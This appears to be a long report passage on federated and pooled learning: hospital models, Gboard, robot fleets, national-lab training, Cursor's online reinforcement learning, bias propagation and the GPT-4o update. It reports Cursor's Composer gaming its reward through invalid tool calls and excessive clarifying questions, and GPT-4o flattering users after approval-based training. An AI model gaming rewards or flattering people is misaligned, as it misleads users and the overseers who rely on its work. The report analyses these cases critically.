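Hospitals usually have less data relative to the difficulty of the task, and pooling helps more of them. In *Exploring the limits of localization*, Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026) predicted kidney injury after heart surgery at 23 American hospitals. At every hospital, the best model used data from several hospitals. When a federated method replaced pooled records, the local model performed better at only one to five hospitals, depending on the severity of injury. These were mostly the largest hospitals, and the margins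 were small. The federated method combined the predictions of trained local models instead of averaging their parameters, so the result does not show how well federated averaging would have performed. Cao and colleagues also note that the hospitals were fairly similar.

Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, did use federated averaging, on data from 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated averaging raised a small neural network's AUC (the ranking score used in the hospital comparison earlier) by 0.060 on average but lowered it by 0.088 at one hospital. The clear gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients, which fits the threshold.

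At most of the Brazilian hospitals, the 95% confidence interval for the change included zero. The smallest hospital had 86 patients, which left about 17 for testing. With a different kind of model, that hospital's estimated gain was 0.37, but the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.63. Small hospitals have the most to gain from pooling, but they have the most difficulty measuring the gain because they have so few test patients.

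How well a shared model works for a contributor depends on more than the contributor's size. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) reports on one model for five hospital care units, with most of the data from the emergency department. The model did worst on a small medicine unit whose patients were clinically distinct, but it had no such problem on a cardiology unit of similar size.

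A model with high average accuracy can also barely work for one contributor. *When More Parameters Hurt* (Naseer and Shoaib, 2026) fine-tuned a language model to sort news stories into four topics, with the data split very unevenly among ten simulated contributors. Average accuracy reached 80.8%, while the worst-off contributor got 30.7%. At round 5, the average had already passed 75%, while the lowest accuracy for any contributor was 2%. The study used a single random seed, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but anyone monitoring only the average would have missed the failure. Giving small contributors more weight in the average did not fix it.

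Poor accuracy alone is not a reason to leave, because a contributor with very little data might do even worse on its own. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) similarly argues that equal losses are a bad target, because some contributors' data are harder to predict than others'. It proposes training the model so that contributors benefit about equally from taking part. *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026) instead adjusts how long each contributor trains in a round. This raised accuracy for the worst-off tenth of contributors and lowered average accuracy by at most one percentage point, although accuracy could fall slightly for the best-off.

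### Alternatives to running the shared model unchanged

The simplest alternative is to adopt the shared model and then fine-tune it on local data. After Yu and colleagues did this for the Reddit users, the purely local model remained better for only 0.04% of them. That share was 1.9% with differential privacy and 18.7% with median aggregation. These figures appear to use whichever of four tuning methods worked best for each user on the test posts, which would make them somewhat optimistic. The median result shows that fine-tuning cannot always make up for a poor starting model.

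Fine-tuning can make a model worse at cases its owner has not seen recently. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025) tested each contributor's tuned model on the other contributors' data. As tuning continued, accuracy on that data fell, while accuracy on local data rose or stayed level. Neither smaller learning rates nor a penalty for moving far from the shared model prevented this, but training the final layer first and then the whole network helped. Losing accuracy on other contributors' data matters to a hospital because its future patients may resemble another hospital's current ones.

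Tuning the shared model takes modest upkeep, since each contributor has to repeat it when a new shared model arrives but the server's procedure stays the same. Testing is harder, because each of a thousand contributors now runs a different model and the coordinator has tested none of them. Few contributors have enough data to test their own models. If a model fails in one case in 1,000, a test on 300 cases has only a 26% chance of including at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 cases.

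Contributors can keep more of the model in common by sharing the lower layers, which extract general features from the input, and each training a private top layer that turns those features into predictions. For the Reddit model trained by plain averaging, tuning only the top layer gave the largest total improvement of the four methods. Engineers can test the shared layers once, but they still have to test each complete model for errors in its predictions. When an update changes the lower layers, the old top layers may no longer work with them, so contributors have to retrain and retest. If the top layers also stay private during training, the server never holds a complete model to test before release.

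Contributors can also split into clusters, each with its own shared model. Suppose the ten hospitals with $t^2=0.2$ form two groups of five, and the true averages within each group have a variance of only 0.05. The expected error is then $10/500+0.8(0.05)=0.06$, compared with 0.19 in a single pool and 0.1 for a hospital working alone. The coordinator maintains and tests two models instead of ten, which makes clustering the easiest form of personalisation to oversee.

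Deciding which contributors belong in the same cluster is difficult. Secure aggregation stops the server from comparing individual updates, although each contributor can test every cluster's model on its own data and pick the best. The right cluster may also change as a contributor's data change. Some systems for language models combine clusters with low-rank adapters. *FedHFT* (2025) groups contributors and gives them partly personal adapters, while *Task-Centric Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026) groups tasks and chooses an adapter each time someone uses the model. The second design works better when a user's requests change, but engineers must test both the adapters and the rule that chooses among them.

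Finally, a contributor can decline the update and keep its previous model. It already knows how that model behaves, and it can run the new one alongside to compare them before deciding whether to switch. The coordinator then has to support several versions, and any updates the contributor sends from an old version are stale. The contributor also misses any corrections in the new model.

How much a departure harms the others depends on who leaves. The Reddit users who would have done better alone could leave almost without harming the rest. Cao and colleagues found that the largest hospitals gained least from the network but helped the small ones a great deal, so their departure would do much more harm.

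On this evidence, requiring everyone to run the same model is hard to justify when contributors differ a lot. It makes more sense to offer the shared model to everyone as a starting point, and for contributors with enough data to run a local comparison before adopting it.

### Contributors who take part more often

The comparisons so far take the weights in the average as given. In practice, the weights also depend on who takes part, an effect called *participation bias*. A phone that charges on Wi-Fi every night can join many more rounds than one that is often switched off, so its owner's typing has more influence on the model everyone receives.

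Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026), in *FEDERAGE*, work out what the server minimises when it gives equal weight to every update it receives. If $m$ contributors take part in each round and contributor $i$ is among them with probability $q_i$, the objective is

$$\sum_i p_i F_i(w),\qquad p_i=\frac{q_i}{m},$$

where $F_i$ is contributor $i$'s average loss. Someone who takes part six times as often therefore counts six times as much.

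In their illustration, three of five contributors each take part with probability 0.3 and the other two with probability 0.05. If one takes part per round, the frequent three have 90% of the weight, instead of the 60% they would have with equal weights. Suppose the model has one parameter, each contributor's loss is the squared distance between that parameter and its preferred value, and the frequent three prefer 0 while the other two prefer 10. The best value is 4 with equal weights but 1 with the participation weights. As a result, each infrequent contributor's loss rises from 36 to 81, and each frequent contributor's loss falls from 16 to 1.

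This error is separate from client drift, and shorter local training does not remove it. Rahimi and Kalogerias prove that, for convex losses, averaging converges to the minimum of the participation-weighted objective. The server could correct the weights if it had each contributor's participation rate, but Rahimi and Kalogerias assume that it doesn't.

The FedeRage method has contributors give more weight in training to examples that the model handles badly. Each contributor keeps a threshold set so that roughly the highest fraction $\alpha$ of losses across the pool falls above it. It multiplies the gradient by $(1-\gamma)+\gamma/\alpha$ when the loss is above the threshold and by $1-\gamma$ when it is below, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the multipliers are 5.5 and 0.5. Contributors that rarely take part tend to have high losses,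 so their updates grow without the server having to identify them.

Rahimi and Kalogerias tested FedeRage against federated averaging on image tasks with 30 simulated contributors, three of whom held the rarest kinds of image and seldom took part. On pictures of clothing, federated averaging was 75.1% accurate when everyone was equally likely to take part and 61.8% accurate when participation was uneven. FedeRage was 84.0% accurate in both cases. On a harder set of small photographs, uneven participation lowered the accuracy of federated averaging by less than one point, so the damage varies a lot between tasks. The proofs do not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. FedeRage gives more weight to mislabelled data, because such data produce high losses too.

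Reweighting updates can't help a contributor that sends none. *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (2026) reports that a shared model works markedly worse for a participant missing from training, though the loss is smaller when others hold similar data. If a contributor leaves the pool because the shared model suits it badly, it has no weight in later rounds, and the next model may suit it even less. The Reddit users whom Yu and colleagues removed lost only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, but a hospital whose patients are unlike any other contributor's could lose far more.

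## What have working systems gained from pooled learning?

Participation bias was a problem for Gboard. Google's old training system used data from fewer than a quarter of the available phones for one Gboard model. Daly and colleagues announced a replacement on 2 October 2026, and their paper compares the two systems on real phones.

### Gboard's old and new systems

In the old system, the phones did the training. For the models in the paper, each round needed 6,500 phones to be available at the same time, and a phone that had contributed could not take part again for a fixed period, such as six days. Engineers had to choose this period carefully because the number of available phones varies with the time of day.

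The new system collects the data first and trains on it afterwards:

1. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service that runs in a trusted execution environment. It checks that a public log lists both the service's software and the programs that may use the data.
2. The phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them.
3. When enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the training program in other trusted execution environments.
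4. The key service gives these machines the decryption keys only if they are running a program that the phones agreed to.
5. The program trains on the stored examples for thousands of rounds, adds the noise that differential privacy requires, and releases the model to Google's engineers.

Google first built the key service for a system that studies how people use AI tools. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* and warn that an operator might still learn something from the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes to run.

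The decryption keys expire, which limits how long Google can spend on the whole process. If the keys last 30 days and collection takes six, the program has 24 days to produce its results. The system also restricts where a program can resume after a crash. If a program releases a model every ten rounds and its machines fail in round 206, a replacement can resume only from rounds 200 to 205, because repeating an earlier round would release the same result again with different noise. Someone with several such copies could average them to remove part of the noise.

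Daly and colleagues measured coverage on a Japanese model. Over 38 days and 3,000 rounds, 35.5 million phones were available to the old system at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. The server never gave 20.5 million of them any work. Another 6.5 million received work at least once but never finished it. The new system took in 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. (The two counts cover different periods, so the uploads are not half of the 35.5 million phones.)

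Both runs drew 6,500 contributions in each of 3,000 rounds, or 19.5 million in all. That averages 2.3 contributions per participating phone in the old system and 1.1 per upload in the new one. In the new system, phones that are often available no longer have extra weight once their data are in the store, but phones that miss the collection period still have no influence.

Using each phone less often also improves privacy. The added noise has to hide the phone that contributes most, so more contributions from one phone require more noise. For an English model after 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of contributions from one phone was eight in the old system and three in the new one. The new system had 11.8 million uploads ready before training began, so it could go through them all, which takes about 1,800 rounds, before reusing any. In the old system, a phone could contribute again after as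 few as 561 rounds. The old system would have needed about 85% more noise to match the new one's privacy guarantee.

Google then tested English models from the new system on some Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. Daly and colleagues report a privacy loss of 0.215 for the best new model and 0.641 for the model already in use, measured in zero-concentrated differential privacy, where lower is better. With $\delta$ at $10^{-10}$, the standard conversion gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old. Ignoring $\delta$, this means one phone's data could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 100 with the new model and about 4,000 with the old. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

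Typing speed and the share of suggested words that people changed stayed about the same. Google, which tested its own product, describes the usability results as neutral but doesn't give the figures. It also claims better accuracy in the paper's abstract, but the benefits in this test were stronger privacy and faster training.

Training now happens entirely on Google's servers, so a phone's processor no longer limits the model's size. So far, the new system's largest model has 10 million parameters, which phones could already handle. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the trusted hardware and faster communication between the machines.

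### Ninety-six robots with one policy

The Gboard test compared two ways of pooling, so it could not show how much pooling adds. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from robots. The team, from Tsinghua University, Infinigence AI and the robots' manufacturer, AgiBot, trained fleets of up to 96 two-armed robots on five tabletop tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box.

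All the robots working on a task used the same *policy*, a model that turns camera images, joint positions and a written instruction into movements. The policy ran on cloud servers, which sent each robot about a second of movement at a time. The robots sent back recordings of their attempts, which the servers used to train the policy. No robot trained its own copy, so there were no parameters to average.

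People first trained the policy by demonstrating each task, which produced an average success rate of 36.3%. They then watched the robots try the tasks and took control when something went wrong. Training on those corrections raised the average to 81.0%. After that, operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the table and watched for safety problems, but nobody gave any more demonstrations or corrections.

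A failure mark doesn't identify the movement that caused the failure, so the training method uses failures only to choose which successful movements the policy trains on more often. Suppose a robot drops the charger while packing a phone box. The system takes a clip of up to three seconds, ending about a third of a second before the attempt ended. It compares the images and joint positions in this clip with the successful recordings in the pool, including those from other robots, and picks the ten with the most similar passages. It then extends each passage by a second in both directions and trains the policy more often on the movements in these longer passages.

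Each short sequence of movements $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the system picks sequences for training in proportion to their weights. After every search it sets

$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\,w_i + o_i ,$$

where $o_i$ is the fraction of the sequence that lies inside a passage the search has just found. A sequence that lies wholly inside a passage gains 1. If no later search finds it, half of that gain is gone after five or six more searches. Training therefore concentrates on whatever the robots have been failing at recently.

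Chao Yu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this to work. They model a task as independent stages, where stage $k$ fails with probability $\phi_k$ and the robot succeeds only if it completes every stage. In this model, a successful example from stage $k$ raises the overall success rate by an amount proportional to $\phi_k^2$. An example from a stage that fails 30% of the time therefore raises it nine times as much as one from a stage that fails 10% of the time.

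Every 500 training steps, the servers switched to the latest policy. The robots' next attempts supplied new successes to imitate and new failures to search with.

### What the robots gained

Chao Yu and colleagues tested each policy 60 times on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. The table gives the results for the largest fleet they used on each task.

| Task | Robots in training | Starting policy | After fleet learning |
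|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and placing the phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

On the packing task, failures fell from 25 in 120 attempts to 2, far more than chance would explain. On flower arranging, they fell from 2 to 1, which could easily be luck. Six people also tried each task by remote control, and their success rate averaged 16.7 percentage points below the trained policy's. The scoring may have put them at a disadvantage, since a pause of more than eight seconds counted as a failure on three of the tasks.

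Two other learning methods started from the same policies. RLT, which used a single robot and continued to receive human corrections, had an average success rate 12.3 points below that of fleet learning. RECAP, which learned from many robots' recordings as well as human corrections, was 11.5 points behind. On the packing task it reached 75.0%, slightly below the starting policy. Because RECAP also had a whole fleet's experience, how a method uses pooled data seems to matter a great deal. But RECAP had only one round of training, while fleet learning kept collecting new attempts with its improved policies.

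The strongest evidence on this point comes from an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. With 16 robots on the packing task, the full method reached 86.7%. When Chao Yu and colleagues switched off the search and trained on all the pooled successes equally, the policy reached only 64.2%, 15 points below the policy it started from, even though it imitated only successful attempts.

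The result also shows the limits of their proof, which covers one small update on attempts that the current policy has just made. Under the proof's assumptions, training equally on all successes should improve the policy, and adding the search should improve it further. In the experiment, the policy went through many updates on recordings that partly came from older versions, and training equally on all successes made it worse.

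Another test changed how often the robots received a new policy. Success was 75.0% with an update every 100 training steps, 86.7% with one every 500 and 80.0% with one every 1,500. Chao Yu and colleagues suggest that very frequent updates leave too little time to gather experience with each version. The 120 attempts test each finished policy but don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

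Larger fleets generally did better. On the packing task, success rose from 79.2% before fleet learning to 86.7% with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96, though chance could account for the 16-robot gain. With eight robots, fleet learning made the policy worse on both packing and stool assembly. A small pool may not contain a success that matches the situation in which a robot fails.

These experiments held collection time per robot fixed, so 96 robots supplied about six times as much experience as 16. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of many different robots from the benefit of more data. Running 16 robots for six times as long would help separate the two effects.

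### How the fleet was run

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch. The robots made 9,834 attempts. A typical recording took up 1.58 gigabytes, so the total was probably about 15 terabytes. Faults stopped at least one robot every 22 minutes on average, but the others kept working, and the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults.

This worked because no robot had to wait for another. Chao Yu and colleagues estimated from the run's timing records that the fleet would have collected only 33% as many attempts if every policy update had waited for one attempt from each robot. Faults explain a small part of the loss, and most of the rest comes from uneven pauses between attempts and differences in attempt length. Physical robots therefore gain much more from asynchronous collection than phones do, because a keyboard's server can easily replace a slow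 phone with another.

The method doesn't need experts to control the robots during fleet learning, but it still needs people for every attempt. Outside the lunch break, operators had to label about 24 attempts a minute and reset the table after them. Doubling the number of robots would roughly double this work, unless a machine could judge success and the task reset itself.

The researchers did not test long unsupervised operation. The robots were all the same model and worked at one site, and each policy learned a single task. The experiments therefore can't show whether a policy would forget one task while learning another, or whether it would keep improving for months as the objects and surroundings changed. The researchers also did not test what happens when operators mislabel many attempts.

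### Three laboratories that exchange parameters

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are US national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. Much of their research is not on the internet, so commercial language models answer questions about it poorly. The laboratories also can't easily show their records to one another. They spent about a year building a shared language model called Chandler and had a prototype by December 2025, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025).

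Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own supercomputer, and a server combines the copies by federated averaging. The laboratories' computing executives signed a memorandum allowing the parameters to move between sites. Researchers tested the quality of the final model's answers.

*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes how the team continued training Meta's Llama 3 models, which anyone can download, on two sets of text. The first is the laboratories' own documents, with about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at Sandia and different amounts at the others. The second is about 2 billion tokens of public research papers that appeared after the Llama models' training data ended. The team can split these papers among the laboratories or train on them all in one place, to compare a federated model with an ordinary one.

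| Model size | All papers in one place | Sandia's third only | Federated, eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion | 38 hours | 12 hours | Unfinished in August 2026 |

The 70-billion-parameter model trained faster than the 8-billion one because the team gave it 64 processors instead of four. If coordination took no time and the sites worked at the same speed, a federated run would last about as long as training on Sandia's third of the data. The federated run took four hours longer than that for the small model and 13 hours longer for the medium one, although some of the extra time may have been spent waiting in a supercomputer's queue.

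The prototype shows that three institutions with different hardware can train one language model together. Carlson reports training times but no accuracy scores, so the prototype doesn't yet show whether the shared model answers better than one trained on a single laboratory's data, or nearly as well as one trained on all the laboratories' data combined. The hospital studies described earlier made such comparisons, but with much smaller models.

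The size of the models caused most of the practical problems. One copy of the largest model takes up about 130 gigabytes, so sending it from three laboratories to a server and back would move about 780 gigabytes per round without compression. The team also considered *swarm learning*, in which a randomly chosen participant does the averaging, but the participants' machines had too little memory for the larger models. Carlson says memory is no longer the bottleneck because the software has improved. Lost connections are still a problem, because the server and the laboratories must stay in constant contact even though they have nothing to send most of the time.

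The documents stay at their own laboratory, but a language model can memorise passages and repeat them to someone at another site. Sandia Lab News says the team is still researching how to prevent this.

Another reason to exchange parameters, besides secrecy, is that scientific data can be too large to bring together in one place, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*.

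### Coding models that learn from their users

Cursor is a code editor with built-in language models. Its developers train two of these models on users' responses to them, a form of *online reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. In the online version, the actions and rewards come from live use.

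Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how this works for Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

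$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25 .$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. To train it, Cursor estimates how the average reward $J$ changes with the parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the suggestion, $R(s,a)$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model makes that suggestion. An accepted suggestion changes the parameters to make similar suggestions more likely, and a rejected one changes them to make similar suggestions less likely.

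This formula requires an average over suggestions from the current model. Once an update changes the parameters, the recorded suggestions come from an older model and no longer give a correct estimate. Cursor therefore releases the updated model to users and collects their responses before taking the next step. In September 2025 this cycle took one and a half to two hours. Cursor's users have to work with the intermediate models because their reactions are the training data, whereas Gboard's users never type with intermediate models.

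Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted 28% more of those it made. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), so users got about as much help with fewer interruptions. But acceptance is only a rough measure of quality, because a programmer can accept code that contains a mistake.

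In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that simulated programming tasks can reproduce a computer quite well but not the person directing the work. They therefore gather billions of tokens from real sessions, turn users' reactions into rewards and update all the model's parameters. They then test the new version and release it if it is not significantly worse. The full cycle takes about five hours.

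In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error, so readers can't tell how precise these small differences are. Jain doesn't describe how Cursor compared the two Tab models. Cursor's results are claims about its own product, and outsiders can check much less than in the robot study, which reports its test procedure and the number of attempts.

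Jackson and colleagues give more detail about what went wrong. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which the model had made an invalid call. The model therefore avoided the penalty for failing a difficult task if it made an invalid call, and training made such calls more common. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

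The other problem involved clarifying questions. The reward partly depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Training therefore favoured asking the user a question over attempting a risky edit. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer did it, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor's staff noticed this in their monitoring data and changed the reward.

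Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live training than in simulated training, because real users object when a model fails to do its job. This is plausible where users complain quickly and the reward reflects their complaints. The reward did not reflect the problem with the clarifying questions, and people had to find it in a graph. A less visible habit, such as writing code that works today but is hard to maintain, might not draw complaints in time.

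### Agents that share written skills

*Agents* (language models that use tools to carry out tasks) can also pool written skills in a shared store, which they search when they begin a task. A person or an automatic test may check each entry before it enters the store.

A written lesson avoids the dilution caused by averaging, but other agents have to find it and follow it. If a search returns a note in 80% of the cases where it applies, and agents then follow it 90% of the time, the lesson affects 72% of those cases. A note that is mistaken or contains an unwanted goal can spread just as widely.

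None of the systems above pools written skills, so their results don't show how much agents gain from doing so. The robot ablation suggests that a collection of successful examples may not be enough alone. The robots improved only when a search picked out the successes that matched their recent failures, and a store of agents' methods might have the same weakness.

A fair test would keep the model fixed and give the same tasks to three groups of agents: one with a shared store, one in which each agent keeps private notes, and one with no notes. The group with private notes is needed because an agent might get most of the benefit from its own experience. The test should also count the failures that bad notes cause.

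### What is pooled, who approves it and how fast it spreads

| System | What the instances pool | Who approves an update | How fast it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard's 2026 system | Encrypted typing examples | Google's staff, with a live test on some users | After about three weeks of training and a live test |
| Robot fleet | Recordings that people have marked as successes or failures | Nobody during training; researchers test the finished policy | Every 500 training steps |
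| Three laboratories | Parameters | Executives approve the exchange in advance; researchers test the final model | Eight rounds in 28 hours for the 8-billion-parameter prototype |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Jain describes no approval step | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Users' reactions to its work | Cursor, after a set of tests | As often as every five hours |
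| Written skills | Text or code | Whoever controls the store, if anyone | At the next search |

The robot study gives the clearest evidence that a model improves when more instances contribute. The larger Gboard test shows instead that Google can pool data more privately and quickly without making typing worse. Cursor's figures suggest that users' reactions can improve a model, though the size of the improvement is hard to verify. The three laboratories have shown only that the training is possible.

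Much of the difference in speed comes from how the systems learn. Gboard can train on typing that people did with any version of the keyboard, so its data stays usable through a long review. Cursor's method needs responses to the current model, so every hour of review delays the next step. The robots did worse when updates were too rare, and worse still when they were too frequent. Developers who train on live use therefore have a reason to keep reviews short, even when a longer review would catch more errors.

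## How does an error reach every instance at once?

A hurried review is riskier for some errors than for others. Suppose 1,000 contributors have equal weight, and a fault on one of them makes its update wrong by 1 in some parameter. The combined update is then wrong by 0.001, too little for most users to notice. If all 1,000 updates are wrong by 1 in the same direction, the combined update is also wrong by 1, and every instance that adopts it gets the error at full size. (These are honest mistakes. An attacker can send a much larger update to overcome the dilution.)

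Most errors fall somewhere in between. If the contributors' errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the error in the average of $n$ updates has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n+\left(1-\frac1n\right)\rho}.$$

If each contributor's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of 1,000 uncorrelated errors has a standard deviation of about $0.03\sigma$. With a correlation of 0.01 between contributors, it is $0.105\sigma$, and even a million contributors only reduce it to $0.100\sigma$. Adding contributors averages out their individual errors but not the error they share.

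### What contributors have in common

Every phone in a keyboard system runs the same training program. If that program strips accents from words, every phone sends an update that trains the model to write "cafe", even though the phone is working as designed. Wrong labels, a badly chosen reward or a flaw in the base model can also introduce the same error into every update. Cursor's rule of discarding sessions with invalid tool calls was an error of this kind, and data from more users would only have reinforced it.

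The same rules about who may contribute also apply to everyone. In *Who Trains Matters*, Morishita (2026) distinguishes the participation bias described earlier from *enrolment bias*, which arises when device requirements, software versions or consent rules keep some people out of the pool altogether. If only recent phones can train the model, all the updates come from their owners, and averaging more of them won't bring in anyone else. Morishita partly corrects this by reweighting contributors to match known population totals, though only in experiments on synthetic data with a simple model.

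### Bias that spreads from a few contributors

An error can survive the averaging even if only some participants start with it. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, divided American census data among 51 parties, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico. Each party had 1,000 records for training and 2,000 for testing. The parties trained small neural networks to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance or had a job. In a fourth task, the networks judged from a photograph whether a celebrity was young.

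Chang and Shokri measured bias by comparing how often the model gave a positive prediction to men and women with the same true answer. A gap of 0.2 could mean that the model recognises 70% of the high-earning men but only 50% of the high-earning women. The table gives the average gap on the parties' own test data over five runs.

| Task | Each party alone | One model trained on all records | Federated averaging |
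|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Public health insurance | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Employment | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Age from photographs | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

On the income task, federated averaging raised accuracy from 73.8% to 78.5% but widened the fairness gap by about a third. Pooling narrowed the gap on the insurance and employment tasks, where the states' populations were more alike. So pooling can make a model more or less fair, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

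The average for the income task also hides opposite effects. Pooling gave a fairer model to parties whose own models were very biased, but a less fair one to those whose own models were nearly fair. To measure each party's effect on the others, Chang and Shokri recalculated each round's average without that party's update and checked how the others' gaps changed. The more biased a party's own model was, the more its updates tended to widen everyone else's gap.

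Much of the effect traces to 104 of the network's 1,792 parameters, the ones applied to the input for the person's sex. Training at a biased party made these parameters larger, and averaging passed part of the increase to every party. Multiplying the 104 parameters by 0.1 in the finished model cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96.

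Several biased parties pushed the same few parameters in the same direction, round after round, so their errors were partly shared and were diluted less than each party's weight of one fifty-first would suggest. The choice of algorithm made little difference. FedProx, FedOpt and two other methods gave gaps of about 0.20, and SCAFFOLD gave a smaller gap but lower accuracy than the parties achieved alone. Correcting the error where it started did help. When each party reweighted its own training records to balance the sexes, the gap fell to 0.045, although the gap between racial groups stayed about the same.

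Chang and Shokri also conclude that federated averaging adds bias, because its gap on the income task was wider than that of a centralised model trained on all the records. That comparison is less certain, because the centralised model's gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.030, which is larger than the difference between the two models' gaps. The photograph results also suggest that federated averaging adds bias, but Chang and Shokri divided the photographs among the parties at random, so a few unusually biased parties are unlikely to explain those results.

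Later papers support the idea without repeating the experiment. *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (2024) plots one contributor's fairness before and after aggregation to show how averaging can pass on bias. *Friends in Unexpected Places* (2024) compares two ways of clustering contributors. The one that starts by training a model for everybody is less fair, which the paper attributes to bias propagation. That explanation comes from an experiment with six simulated contributors.

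A coordinator who monitors only the average could easily miss this kind of error, as in the news-sorting study described earlier. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, argue that privacy protections make such failures especially hard to find, because the server has no access to the contributors' data or their models' answers. Their paper is a taxonomy and a review of twelve benchmarks, so it doesn't show how often these failures happen.

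### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of one bad update reaching a very large number of people is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company was updating the model. Engineers fine-tuned a model on good example answers and then trained it by reinforcement learning. The reward combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and helpful and whether users liked it.

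OpenAI's April update included several changes meant to help the model make better use of feedback, remember users better and draw on fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but together they produced a model that flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

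OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for illustration, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of $w$ and the main reward has the rest, the frank answer scores $0.8-0.3w$ overall and the flattering one scores $0.6+0.3w$. Training therefore favours flattery once $w$ exceeds one third. This change affects everyone who uses the model, including people who would have preferred the frank answer.

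Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal OpenAI had just added to the reward, so a model trained to win approval was likely to do well on it.

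OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night engineers quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation). On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release.

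OpenAI trained the model centrally on pooled user feedback. No user's copy of ChatGPT trained itself, and OpenAI didn't average any parameters, so the case can't show how well federated averaging filters errors. But averaging would have preserved this flaw, because it was in the reward, which all the training data had in common. If a million phones had each trained an adapter on their owner's thumbs-ups and a server had averaged the results, most of the updates would have pushed the model towards flattery. Adding more users would only have made the average a more precise estimate of the wrong target.

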